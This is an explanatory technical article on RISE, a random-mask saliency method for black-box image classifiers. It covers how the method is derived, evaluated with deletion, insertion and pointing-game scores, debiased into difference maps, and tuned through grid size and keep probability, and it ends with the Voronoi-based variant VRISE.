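# Random-mask saliency maps: RISE and the methods built on it

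## Saliency maps for models that can only be queried

A saliency map assigns each pixel of an image (or each part of some other input) a number for its importance to one output of a machine-learning model. People usually view it as a heat map laid over the image, with high numbers in red, to check what a prediction was based on. RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) makes such maps and needs only the model's outputs to do so. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), then at Boston University, introduced it in a paper titled *RISE*.

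The first example in the RISE paper is a photograph of several sheep. ResNet50, an image classifier widely used at the time, predicted a cow in it as well as sheep. The RISE map for "cow" is highest on the one black sheep, while the white sheep account for the prediction "sheep". Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the training data may have held few black sheep, but this is a guess, because the map only shows where the evidence for "cow" is. Someone would have to go through the training images to learn why a black fleece counts as such evidence.

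Each map is for one output of the model, so a single picture can have many maps. For a photograph of two birds, the same classifier gave "bird" a probability of 100% and "person" 39%, and the map for "person" mostly highlights the bird on the left.

### Reading the inside, or only asking questions

Many methods build their maps from values inside the network. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes the grids of activations in the last convolutional layer, weights each grid by its average gradient (how fast the class score changes as the activations change), adds the weighted grids, and keeps only the positive part of the sum. This produces a coarse heat map with one forward pass and part of a backward pass, but it requires access to the network's activations and gradients.

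A user of a black-box model, such as one behind a company's web interface, can choose the inputs and read the outputs but has no access to the weights, activations or gradients. The user can still hide part of the input, run the model again and see how the score changes. The score is a single number read off for each input, usually the probability of one class. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), such methods are closer to faithful attribution than pure gradients, since they measure how the model behaves when evidence is kept or removed.

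Black-box methods are also useful when a model's internals are available. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses RISE as a control in comparing explanation methods, because RISE works the same way on every architecture. If a method that uses the internals beats RISE, the study attributes the advantage to the fit between that method and the network. If RISE does as well, using the internals has not improved faithfulness. The inference is reasonable as long as RISE has had enough queries (the study used 4,000 per map), because a RISE map full of sampling noise would also lose, whatever the architecture.

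### Hiding one part at a time

The simplest experiment is older than RISE. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a classifier was using the object in a photograph or just its surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square hid the face but not the ball, the classifier's top answer became "tennis ball". This procedure is called occlusion, and it produces a saliency map directly, since a bigger drop means the covered area is more important.

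Occlusion fails when several parts of the input carry the same evidence. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates this with the expression "1 OR 1", which equals 1. Masking either value alone doesn't change the result, because the other value is still 1. Both values therefore look irrelevant, even though the result depends on them.

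Gradients, like removing features one at a time, can miss redundant features. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) describe a small network with two inputs, both equal to 1, whose output has saturated. Setting either input to 0 doesn't change the output, and the gradient with respect to each input is also zero. Photographs often contain similar redundancy, since a classifier may need only one of a dog's two ears or one sheep in a flock. In *Explaining by Removing*, a survey that fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) warn that removing features individually may assign almost no importance to a group of correlated features that matter a great deal together.

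### Hiding many parts at random

Štrumbelj and Kononenko's remedy is to look at every combination of hidden and visible parts. In their example, each of two values is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when hidden. With both hidden, the result has a three-quarters chance of being 1, and revealing either value makes that certain. Considering all the combinations splits that rise of a quarter equally between them, an eighth each.

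The same thing happens with images. Suppose a picture has two patches, A and B, that each show a sheep, and a third, C, that shows grass. The score is 1 if A or B is visible and 0 if both are hidden. Hiding any one patch leaves the score at 1, so occlusion doesn't distinguish the sheep from the grass. Random masks do, if a coin toss decides whether each patch stays visible. Over many masks, the average score is 1 when A is visible and 1 when B is visible, but only three quarters when C is visible, because both sheep are hidden in a quarter of those images.

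Random hiding can find redundant evidence, but how well it does so depends on how much of the picture it hides. With ten sheep instead of two, if each patch has a one in two chance of staying visible, all the sheep are hidden only once in 1,024 tries, and the gap between sheep and grass shrinks to about 0.001. If each patch has a one in ten chance of staying visible, the gap is about 0.35.

The other difficulty is the number of combinations. The 7 by 7 grid that Petsiuk and colleagues used has 2^49 of them, about 563 trillion. Running all of them through the model would take nearly 18,000 years at a thousand runs a second, whereas occlusion needs only one run per square. A Monte Carlo estimate makes the problem manageable by averaging over a random sample of combinations. The error shrinks as the sample grows, as it does in an opinion poll that uses a few thousand randomly chosen people to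 represent the whole electorate.

RISE draws several thousand random masks, each an array of values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (kept) that covers the image. It multiplies the image by each mask, gives the result to the model, and records the score of the class in question. The saliency map is the average of the masks, weighted by score and corrected for how often the masks leave each pixel visible. This works because, according to the RISE code page, a mask that preserves important parts of the image gets a higher score and so has more weight in the sum. No query depends on the result of another, so anyone with enough machines can run them all at once. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, calls RISE "embarrassingly parallel" for this reason.

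Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a method that could produce a map for any network without access to its internals or a new implementation for each architecture. An earlier method, LIME (2016), also works under these conditions. It queries the model on randomly altered inputs, then fits a simple linear model to the scores. For images, though, LIME usually hides whole superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels), and Petsiuk and colleagues objected that the boundaries of these patches may not match the regions that affect the classifier's output.

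### What goes in place of the hidden pixels

An image classifier requires a value for every pixel, so removing a pixel means replacing its value with another, called the fill value. RISE multiplies the image by the mask, so its fill value is zero, and pixels with intermediate mask values are dimmed.

Setting masked pixels to zero does not always make them black, because most image classifiers preprocess their input, commonly by subtracting an average colour from every pixel. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that applying the mask after this step amounts to filling with whatever colour the preprocessing turns into zero. If the preprocessing subtracts the average colour, the fill is that average, typically a dull grey. Two people who both report running RISE "with zeros" may therefore have shown the model different images.

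Covert and colleagues list several alternatives. Some methods fill the region with a fixed colour such as grey, some extend the neighbouring pixels into it, and some use a generative model to fill in something plausible. Others blur the region, which removes detail but leaves large, smooth shapes such as mountains recognisable. A solid patch adds an edge and a shape that were not in the photograph. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant of occlusion that fills the square with random pixel values, to lower the risk that the network detects the patch as a new feature. With any fill, the score of a masked image always reflects both what was removed and what replaced it.

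### The pointing game, deletion and insertion

Papers on RISE repeatedly use three measures of a map's quality. The pointing game compares the map with human labels, while the deletion and insertion scores test it by running the model again on altered versions of the image.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) devised the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. The tester takes an image in which people have marked the objects, picks a category that is present, say "dog", and makes the map for that category. If the map's highest point lies on any marked dog, it is a hit; otherwise it is a miss. Accuracy for a category is hits divided by hits plus misses, and the overall result is the mean across categories. Zhang and colleagues also widened each marked region by 15 pixels to avoid penalising methods that produce very coarse maps. The score does not depend on whether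 the map covers the whole object or whether the classifier would have named the object correctly. Since the game is trivial when one object fills the picture, they reported separate results for a difficult subset, in which the category takes up less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present.

A test of this kind scores a map by how well it matches human labels of where the object is. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that if a classifier predicts "car" partly because of the road under the car, a map that correctly highlights the road will score lower. They therefore proposed two scores that need no human labels.

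The deletion score asks how fast the prediction collapses when the supposedly important pixels go:

1. Run the model on the intact image and record the score.
2. Rank the pixels by their value in the saliency map, highest first.
3. Set the next batch of pixels to zero, run the model again and record the new score.
4. Repeat until the whole image is blank.
5. Plot the score against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve.

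A smaller area is better. If the score falls in a straight line from 0.9 to zero over the first tenth of the pixels, the area is 0.045. If the same fall is spread over all the pixels, the area is 0.45.

The insertion score instead starts with a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in batches, most important first, until the picture is complete. Here a large area is good, because it means a few well-chosen pixels were enough to recover the prediction.

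Both scores have forerunners in the "deletion game" and "preservation game" of Fong and Vedaldi (2017), *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*. The goal of the deletion game is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the model's score drop, and the goal of the preservation game is to find the smallest region that is enough to keep it up. Fong and Vedaldi used these games to produce an explanation, and despite the "black boxes" in their title, they used the model's gradients to search for the region. Petsiuk and colleagues use their scores to grade finished maps from any method.

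The insertion score starts from a blurred image, while the deletion score replaces pixels with a constant. If insertion started from a blank image, the first restored pixels would form a shape with sharp edges, and the classifier may respond to that shape, for example by reporting a balloon if it is oval. A blurred image has hardly any fine detail of its own, and the restored regions blend into it, so such errors are less severe. Petsiuk and colleagues also note that the blurred start gave higher insertion scores for every method they tried. Blurring would be too weak for deletion, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and from the coarse colour that survives the blur. The score would then barely move even when the map had picked the right pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues used the same two fills for all the methods they compared.

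## What RISE computes and how to read its values

RISE's weighted average of masks is an estimate of a simpler quantity. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the average score of the masked images in which that pixel is visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here I is the image and λ (lambda) is one of its pixels. M is a random mask, which for the moment contains only zeros and ones, and M(λ) is its value at λ. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so I ⊙ M is the image with the pixels where M is 0 blanked out. The function f takes an image and returns the one model score of interest. E is the average over all possible masks, weighted by their probability. The vertical bar restricts that average to masks with M(λ) = 1, which leave the pixel visible.

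Raw RISE values are hard to interpret because the definition leaves out the masked images in which λ is hidden.

### From the definition to the estimate

Taken literally, the definition requires selecting a separate set of masks for every pixel, and a 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues rewrite it as one sum over all the masks that covers the whole image.

The first step is to write the average as a sum. With a small m for one particular mask, and the sum running over all possible masks,

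S(λ) = Σ f(I ⊙ m) · P(M = m | M(λ) = 1)

The last factor is the probability of drawing the mask m, given that the mask leaves λ visible. By the definition of conditional probability, it equals the probability that both things happen divided by the probability of the condition:

P(M = m | M(λ) = 1) = P(M = m and M(λ) = 1) / P(M(λ) = 1)

If m hides λ, the two events in the numerator contradict each other, and the numerator is zero. If m leaves λ visible, drawing m already guarantees that M(λ) = 1, so the numerator is just P(M = m). Since m(λ) is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, the product m(λ) · P(M = m) covers both. Substituting it gives

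S(λ) = 1/P(M(λ) = 1) · Σ f(I ⊙ m) · m(λ) · P(M = m)

The sum no longer needs the condition that the pixel is visible, because the factor m(λ) is zero for every mask that hides it. The probability in front of the sum is the keep probability p, which is also the average value of the mask at λ because each mask is either zero or one there.

What remains is an average over far more masks than anyone can run. The last step replaces it with an average over N randomly drawn masks, M₁, M₂ and so on:

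S(λ) ≈ 1/(p · N) · Σ f(I ⊙ Mₙ) · Mₙ(λ)

To compute this for all pixels at once, RISE multiplies each mask by its score, adds up the results and divides by p · N. For ResNet50, Petsiuk and colleagues used p = 0.5 and N = 8,000 masks, so each pixel is visible in about 4,000 masked images, and dividing its total by 4,000 gives an average. The true count differs slightly from pixel to pixel, which adds to the sampling error.

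Software does not always follow the formula exactly. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise*, part of a library of explanation methods, divides only by the number of masks, so with p = 0.5 the values are half as large but the pixels keep the same order. The code also applies a sigmoid to each class's output, which maps it to the range from 0 to 1 independently of the other classes. A softmax, the usual choice for a classifier, makes the probabilities of all classes sum to one. Using a sigmoid instead can change the order of the pixels, because it changes the relative weights of the masks.

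### Four regions, two rules

Suppose an image has four regions, A, B, C and D, and each is visible with probability one half, independently of the others. There are 16 equally likely masks. The score is 1 if at least one of A, B and C is visible, and 0 otherwise. D is background and never affects the score.

Hiding any one region leaves the score at 1, so occlusion assigns 0 to all four. With RISE, the eight masks that leave A visible all score 1, so A gets the value 1, as do B and C. Of the eight masks that leave D visible, the one that hides A, B and C scores 0 and the other seven score 1, so D gets 7/8.

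If the score is instead 1 only when A, B and C are all visible, then A gets 1/4, because two of the eight masks that leave A visible also leave B and C visible. B and C get 1/4 for the same reason. D gets 1/8, because only one of the eight masks that leave D visible shows all three.

D is irrelevant under both rules, but its value is 7/8 under the first and 1/8 under the second, which is the average score over all 16 masks in each case. D's visibility doesn't affect the score and is independent of which other regions are visible, so the average over the masks that show D equals the average over all masks. In the same way, an irrelevant pixel in a RISE map has a value equal to the average score, which differs from image to image. D's value under the first rule is three and a half times that of a region that is indispensable under the second.

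### Why raw values do not compare between images

The offset is easiest to see in a model whose output is a constant plus a contribution from each part. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (2023) works out this case for concepts extracted from inside a network, but the algebra is the same for regions of an image. When the masks average one half, the RISE value of a part is the constant, plus half the sum of all the contributions, plus half the part's own contribution. Only the last term differs between parts.

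Suppose the constant is 0.1 and the contributions are 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B, 0 for C and −0.1 for D. The RISE values are then 0.45, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25. C has no effect on the score but gets 0.30, and D gets a positive value even though it lowers the score. Occlusion, which handled redundant evidence poorly, returns the exact contributions here.

The same study proves that RISE gets a perfect mark for such a model on the μFidelity test. The test takes many sets of parts and correlates the summed importance of each set with the drop in the model's score when the whole set is removed. Because the sets are all the same size, adding a constant to every importance value doesn't change the correlation, so a map that consists mostly of offset can still get a perfect mark.

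Maps of real images have the same problem. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) shows RISE maps for several traffic signs that the classifier had recognised correctly. The values in one map run from 0.016 to 0.023 and in another from 0.375 to 0.550, so the least important pixel of the second sign has about 16 times the value of the most important pixel of the first.

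The levels of the two maps mostly reflect how well each prediction survives masking, and they don't show that the second prediction rests on more or better evidence. If each picture has at least one irrelevant pixel, the average score of its masked copies lies within the range of its map. With half the picture hidden, the first sign therefore kept an average probability of roughly 2%, and the second kept between 37.5% and 55%. The same applies to two maps of one photograph, such as those for "bird" and "person" in the picture of two birds, because each class has its own average score.

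Hatakeyama and colleagues were mainly concerned that no fixed value in a raw RISE map separates pixels that support the prediction from irrelevant ones, or irrelevant pixels from those that count against it. The values show only whether one pixel is more important than another in the same map.

### The difference map

Covert and colleagues call the RISE quantity the "mean value when included", and note that it disregards all the cases in which the part is missing. Hatakeyama and colleagues put those cases back. Their "debiased" version of RISE, the difference map, subtracts the average score with the pixel hidden from the average score with it visible:

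D(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ] − E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 0 ]

For the four regions the subtraction works out as follows.

| Rule | Region | Average when visible (RISE) | Average when hidden | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of A, B, C is enough | A, B or C | 1 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Any one of A, B, C is enough | D | 7/8 | 7/8 | 0 |
| A, B and C are all needed | A, B or C | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A, B and C are all needed | D | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 |

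The background is now zero under both rules, and each relevant region gets 1/4 under both. The difference map alone therefore cannot show whether any one of the three regions is enough for the prediction or all three are needed. The average score can, because it is 7/8 in the first case and 1/8 in the second.

The difference map needs no further runs of the model. By the derivation above, the first average gives each mask the weight m(λ)/p. The same argument for hidden pixels gives the second average the weight (1 − m(λ))/(1 − p). Subtracting one from the other leaves

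m/p − (1 − m)/(1 − p) = (m − p) / (p(1 − p))

so it is enough to replace m/p in the RISE formula with this expression. A mask that shows the pixel now adds its score with weight 1/p, and a mask that hides the pixel subtracts its score with weight 1/(1 − p). With p = 0.5 the weights are +2 and −2.

A positive value means that the score is higher on average when the pixel is visible, and a negative value means that it is lower. Hatakeyama and colleagues illustrate this with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. In the map for "suit", the area near the suit is positive and the area near the necktie is negative, because ImageNet has separate classes for ties and a classifier's probabilities must sum to one. That constraint also makes the difference values of all the classes sum to zero at every pixel. Evidence for one class is therefore always evidence against some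 other, so a negative area may mean only that an object of another class is visible there.

Hatakeyama and colleagues prove that a pixel gets a value of exactly zero if showing or hiding it never changes the score. The proof pairs each mask that shows the pixel with an otherwise identical mask that hides it. By assumption, the two masked images have the same score. If masks hide each pixel independently of the others, the paired masks are also equally likely within their groups (masks that show the pixel and masks that hide it), so the two groups' average scores are equal and cancel. But actual RISE masks hide whole cells at a time, so a patch of sky that shares a cell with a dog's ear will pick up some of the ear's value.

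The proof does not support their converse reading, that a pixel with a value close to zero has almost no effect. Suppose a photograph shows a bicycle, and the score for "unicycle" is 1 when exactly one of its two wheels is visible and 0 otherwise. With p = 0.5, the second wheel is as likely to be visible as hidden, so the average score is 1/2 whether or not the first wheel is visible. Both wheels get zero, although they are the only parts of the picture that affect the score. With p = 0.1, each wheel would get 0.8. Complete cancellation must be rare in practice, but a part that raises the score in some surroundings and lowers it in others will always look weaker than it is.

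### One identity links the two maps

The overall average score is a mixture of the two averages in the difference map, because a pixel is visible with probability p and hidden with probability 1 − p:

E[f] = p · E[f | visible] + (1 − p) · E[f | hidden]

Subtract this from the RISE value, S = E[f | visible]. The first term on the right leaves (1 − p) · E[f | visible], and the second takes away (1 − p) · E[f | hidden]. So

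S(λ) = E[f] + (1 − p) · D(λ)

In the four-region example with the first rule, A's value is 7/8 + 1/2 · 1/4 = 1, as before. E[f] and p are the same for every pixel of an image, so the two maps rank the pixels in the same order. The pointing game, the deletion score and the insertion score depend only on that order, so both maps get the same result on all three. Hatakeyama and colleagues therefore support their debiasing with side-by-side pictures. The better results they report on a variant of the deletion score are for a further extension that hides regions with several colours.

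The identity also holds for the estimates. If both maps come from the same masks and use the formulas above, you can get the difference map by subtracting the mean of the N scores from the RISE map and dividing the result by 1 − p. The mask values don't have to be 0 or 1, so this also works for the soft-edged masks that RISE uses in practice. Anyone who has kept a RISE map and its scores can therefore convert it. The order of the pixels can change slightly if the software divides by the number of times each pixel was visible, because that number varies across the image.

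The offset does affect how stable the numbers are. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) bounds how much different maps can change when the model's scores change, taking p = 0.5, where the difference map is the Banzhaf value from game theory. If no score changes by more than some small amount, no RISE value changes by more than that amount, but a difference value can change by twice as much. The map as a whole can change more for RISE. When the size of a change is the square root of the summed squares, the study's formulas give RISE a worst case √(d + 1)/2 times that of the difference map, where d is the number of regions, or about 3.5 times for a grid of 49 cells. In this worst case all the RISE values rise or fall together, which changes the offset but not the picture.

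A default setting may determine which of the two maps a user gets. In the toolkit xaitk-saliency, *RISEScoring* turns masks and scores into a map, and according to its documentation, debiasing is off unless the user supplies a probability. *RISEStack*, which packages the whole method, has debiasing on by default, even though its documentation page describes it as the original RISE. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends publishing a heat map together with the assumptions behind it. For RISE, those would include the value of p, the fill value and whether the hidden cases have been subtracted.

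### What rescaling to 0–1 hides

People commonly rescale a map before drawing it by subtracting its lowest value and dividing by its range, so that the lowest pixel becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. This min–max scaling keeps the order of the pixels, but it removes the zero point that the difference map was meant to provide. A RISE map and its difference map become identical after scaling, since they differ only by a shift and a stretch.

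Min–max scaling also hides how large the effects are. The values in the two traffic-sign maps span 0.007 and 0.175, a 25-fold difference, but after scaling both maps run from deep blue to bright red. A map for a class the model hardly responds to will also have a bright red peak, even if that peak is only sampling noise.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on two families of image networks, takes the absolute value of every map before min–max scaling. The stated purpose is to compare where the methods place relevance, without arbitrary differences of scale. But taking absolute values can also change the order of the values in a difference map. In the additive example above, the difference values are 0.3, 0.2, 0 and −0.1. Their absolute values place D, which lowers the score, above C, which has no effect. The raw RISE map starts with the same order as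 the difference map, but its values are all positive, so D stays last.

The alternative is a diverging colour scale, with one colour for positive values, another for negative ones and a neutral shade at zero. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) drew its maps both with absolute values and with a diverging scale. Such a scale suits the difference map but doesn't help with raw RISE, in which zero has no special meaning.

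Comparing several images also requires a common scale. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) points out that scaling each map separately gives every map's maximum the same shade, even when the magnitudes differ drastically. It proposes dividing all the maps in a set by the 99th percentile of their values, which is less sensitive to outliers than the maximum. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) tested a similar choice for maps that show where a concept appears in an image, using 200 images that contained a given tag and 200 that did not. Scaling each map separately substantially increased the activation on images without the tag. Raw RISE maps also need their offset removed before they are put on a common scale, because otherwise the second traffic sign would be red all over and the first blue all over.

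Even on a common scale, a faint difference map can reflect redundant evidence rather than weak evidence. In the earlier example of ten sheep, each animal's difference value is only 1/512 with p = 0.5, while a sheep on its own gets 1. The average score over the masks is 0.999 for the flock and 0.5 for the single sheep, so printing this average beside the map would keep a reader from mistaking redundancy for weakness.

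## How the random masks are made

The formulas above treat a mask as a zero or a one for every pixel. In practice, RISE draws zeros and ones for a much smaller grid and stretches the result over the picture. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, Petsiuk and colleagues do the following:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each set to 1 with probability p = 0.5 and otherwise to 0, independently of the rest.
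2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which turns the jumps between neighbouring cells into gradual slopes.
3. Cut a 224 by 224 window out of the enlarged grid, starting at a random offset of up to 32 pixels down and up to 32 pixels across.

The 32 comes from dividing 224 by 7. The enlarged grid is 32 pixels wider and taller than the image, so the window can shift within it. Seven cells stretched over 256 pixels are each about 37 pixels wide, not 32 as Petsiuk and colleagues say, and the window covers just over six of them in each direction.

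After interpolation, most pixels are partly visible. Each mask value is a weighted average of the four nearest cells, so away from the edges a pixel is fully hidden only if all four cells are 0. With p = 0.5, this happens in one mask out of 16. All four cells are 1 equally often, and in the remaining seven-eighths of the masks the pixel is dimmed.

RISE masks hide less of a picture than you would expect from p, because faint pixels can still carry evidence. In *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, a master's thesis about RISE's masks, Sakowicz (2022) dimmed 50 whole photographs to different levels. At 40% of the original brightness, the classifier ranked the correct class first for 90% of them.

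### Why the cells are large

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons against the simpler method of masking each pixel independently at random. One is that slight changes in pixel values can cause large swings in a classifier's score, so the score may reflect the mask's speckled pattern more than the content it hides. Fine speckle also hides very little. Sakowicz expects that a classifier could still use the whole image with half the pixels missing at random, because it can fill in such small gaps.

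The other reason is the number of possible masks, which is 2^49 for the grid but 2^50,176 for separate pixels. Petsiuk and colleagues say that the larger space needs more samples. It does because masking a single pixel changes the score so little that its effect is hard to detect among the effects of all the others, whereas a cell covers about 1,300 pixels and may contain a dog's whole ear. The number of possible masks alone would not require more samples, just as an opinion poll doesn't need more respondents in a larger country.

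### What enlargement does to the map

The price of large cells is blur. Write g(c) for the 0 or 1 drawn for cell c, and w(c, λ) for the weight that interpolation gives this cell at pixel λ. The mask value is then

M(λ) = Σ w(c, λ) · g(c)

with the sum running over the cells. The weights depend only on the pixel's position, and at every pixel they add up to 1, so the average mask value is still p. Now take only masks with the same offset, put this expression into the RISE formula and change the order of the two sums:

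S(λ) ≈ Σ w(c, λ) · S(c), where S(c) = 1/(p · N) · Σ f(I ⊙ Mₙ) · gₙ(c)

S(c) is the RISE value of a cell. For a fixed offset, the map consists of 49 of these values, enlarged in the same way as the masks. Its 50,176 pixel values hold no more information than those 49 numbers, although the map looks smooth and detailed.

Random offsets improve on this because the final map averages many enlarged cell maps, each with its grid in a slightly different place. A peak therefore no longer has to sit at the centre of a fixed cell. Sakowicz shows maps made without the offsets, and the grid lines are still recognisable in them even though the masks had soft edges.

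Averaging blurred maps doesn't make them sharp, however. Suppose the score is a sum of contributions a(μ) from single pixels μ, each multiplied by its mask value. The difference map is then

D(λ) = Σ a(μ) · K(λ, μ)

where K(λ, μ) is the average over all offsets of Σ w(c, λ) · w(c, μ). K is above zero only if some cell influences both pixels, which can happen up to two cells apart. One important pixel therefore appears as a soft spot that reaches about 73 pixels in each direction.

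The offset is nearly equally likely to take any value up to a full cell, so K is approximately a cubic B-spline, a bell-shaped curve, along each row. Two such curves of equal height merge into a single peak if their centres are less than one and a third cells (about 49 pixels) apart. With the original settings, a dog's two eyes 30 pixels apart would appear as one spot between them, however many masks were used. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) raises the same problem for tissue images, where the size and spacing of the masks limit the map's resolution.

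The soft weighting also has a benefit. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested more than 300 combinations of RISE's components and alternatives to them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three classifiers. They removed pixels from least to most important, then in the opposite order, and measured the difference between the average scores. With square cells, weighting each pixel by the soft masks instead of giving every pixel in a cell the same value raised the difference from 15.9% to 17.6%. Blurring the masks with a Gaussian filter instead of bilinear interpolation did not change the results significantly. These figures average over several ways of choosing which cells to hide, and none of the tests used random offsets, so they are better evidence of the value of soft weighting than of the quality of standard RISE.

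### Choosing the grid size

Smaller cells let the map show finer detail, but the masks then cut objects into more pieces. Suppose an object fills a square of four cells on a 7 by 7 grid, and the classifier recognises it only if all of it is visible. With p = 0.5, one mask in 16 shows the whole object, or about 500 out of 8,000. On a 14 by 14 grid the same object fills 16 cells, and only one mask in 65,536 shows all of them, so a set of 8,000 masks would probably include none.

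Real classifiers are usually less demanding, but Sakowicz saw the same trade-off. Grids with fewer than six cells a side gave coarse maps that settled quickly, and grids with more than 12 gave noisy maps unless there were more than 10,000 masks. In a test with ResNet50, 200 ImageNet photographs and 4,000 masks per map, square cells produced these averages:

| Grid | Deletion, p = 0.25 | Deletion, p = 0.5 | Insertion, p = 0.25 | Insertion, p = 0.5 | Pointing game, p = 0.25 | Pointing game, p = 0.5 |
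|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 0.112 | 0.126 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 77% | 71% |
| 5 by 5 | 0.101 | 0.110 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 84% | 79% |
| 7 by 7 | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.648 | 0.658 | 89% | 85% |
| 9 by 9 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.646 | 0.661 | 90% | 86% |

Lower scores are better for deletion, and higher scores are better for the other two. Most of the improvement comes before the grid reaches 7 by 7, and 9 by 9 adds little. Finer grids do not always improve poor maps. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* found no systematic gain from them on photographs of manufactured goods.

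No single grid suits a picture with both large and small objects. Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE sometimes gives noisy maps, especially when objects vary in size.

### Choosing the keep probability

The best p depends on how the parts of a picture combine as evidence. If k parts must all be visible, a mask keeps all of them with probability p^k, and each part gets a difference value of p^(k−1). If any one of the k parts is enough, each gets (1 − p)^(k−1). With four parts and p = 0.1, the values are 0.001 when all are needed and 0.73 when one is enough. With p = 0.9 the values swap, and with p = 0.5 both are 0.125. A low p brings out redundant evidence, like the flock of sheep, while a high p brings out parts that must all be visible. If the kind of evidence is unknown, 0.5 is a reasonable starting point.

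The table gives some support for a lower p. On every grid, p = 0.25 did better than 0.5 on deletion and on the pointing game, although 0.5 had the better insertion score on three of the four grids. Sakowicz recommends a value between 0.2 and 0.5, largely based on a sweep of 2,352 combinations of settings on two photographs that turned out not to be very typical of the larger sample.

One of the thesis's examples shows what can go wrong when p is high. In a map for the dog breed "bull mastiff", the area around the eyes and snout had some of the lowest values in the picture. Sakowicz found that these features also raised the scores for "pug" and "Shih-Tzu". When most of the dog was already visible, revealing the face therefore raised those scores and lowered the one for "bull mastiff". When less of the dog was visible, the face was needed to recognise it, and maps made with a low p did not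 have these low values around the face.

Published settings vary widely. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) runs RISE with a 6 by 6 grid, p = 0.1 and 6,000 masks, so the average grid has fewer than four visible cells, compared with about 25 in the original RISE settings. The pathology review recommends reporting the number, size and spacing of the masks.

### Masks that hide everything

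A small grid and a low p produce many useless masks. A 4 by 4 grid with p = 0.1 has no visible cell with probability 0.9^16, so about 19% of the masks hide the whole picture. An empty mask adds nothing to the weighted sum but still counts towards N, which lowers all values of the map equally, while a mask with every cell visible raises them all equally. Neither helps locate the evidence, and each requires a full run of the model. With the original 7 by 7 grid and p = 0.5, such masks almost never occur.

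Sakowicz fixes this by drawing the grids as usual and replacing any that are all 0 or all 1 until none remain. Checking takes time, so the program skips it when the chance of such a grid is below a limit set by the user. Maps made this way converged faster, mostly during the first few hundred masks.

Replacing the empty grids also raises the average share of visible cells, from 10% to about 12% in the 4 by 4 example. Dividing by the old p would make all the values too high, and a comparison with ordinary RISE at "the same p" would not be quite fair. Sakowicz's method avoids the scaling problem by dividing each mask's score by that mask's own average value.

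### Irregular cells

The thesis's method, VRISE (Voronoi-RISE), combines this guarantee with cells of a different shape. It scatters random points over the image and assigns each pixel to the nearest point, which divides the image into irregular polygons called Voronoi cells. It then picks some polygons at random to stay visible, draws them at full resolution and softens their edges with a Gaussian blur. VRISE switches between many sets of polygons instead of shifting one grid. It needed about 100 sets to match the quality RISE gets from random offsets, and Sakowicz recommends 500.

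Sakowicz hoped that irregular shapes would fit objects better than squares, particularly when the cells are large. To test the effect of shape alone, Sakowicz matched the blur strength to RISE's and ran both methods on all 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, with 49 cells and p = 0.5.

| Classifier | Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
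| ResNet50 | RISE | 0.0988 | 0.6582 | 87.3% |
| ResNet50 | VRISE | 0.0917 | 0.6659 | 86.0% |
| VGG16 | RISE | 0.0880 | 0.5971 | 86.0% |
| VGG16 | VRISE | 0.0807 | 0.6043 | 84.5% |

VRISE was slightly better than RISE on deletion and insertion and slightly worse on the pointing game. For unknown reasons, the thesis's insertion scores for RISE are well below those Petsiuk and colleagues published (0.66 against 0.73 for ResNet50), so the VRISE figures are comparable only with the thesis's own RISE runs.

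VRISE helped most when the cells were large. On the 200 photographs, with 16 cells and p = 0.5, it raised pointing-game accuracy from 71% to 76% and improved the deletion score from 0.126 to 0.109. With 81 cells, accuracy fell from 86% to 84%. The gains also tended to be larger for pictures with several objects of the same class. But the masks take longer to make than RISE's, and maps from repeated runs agree slightly less.

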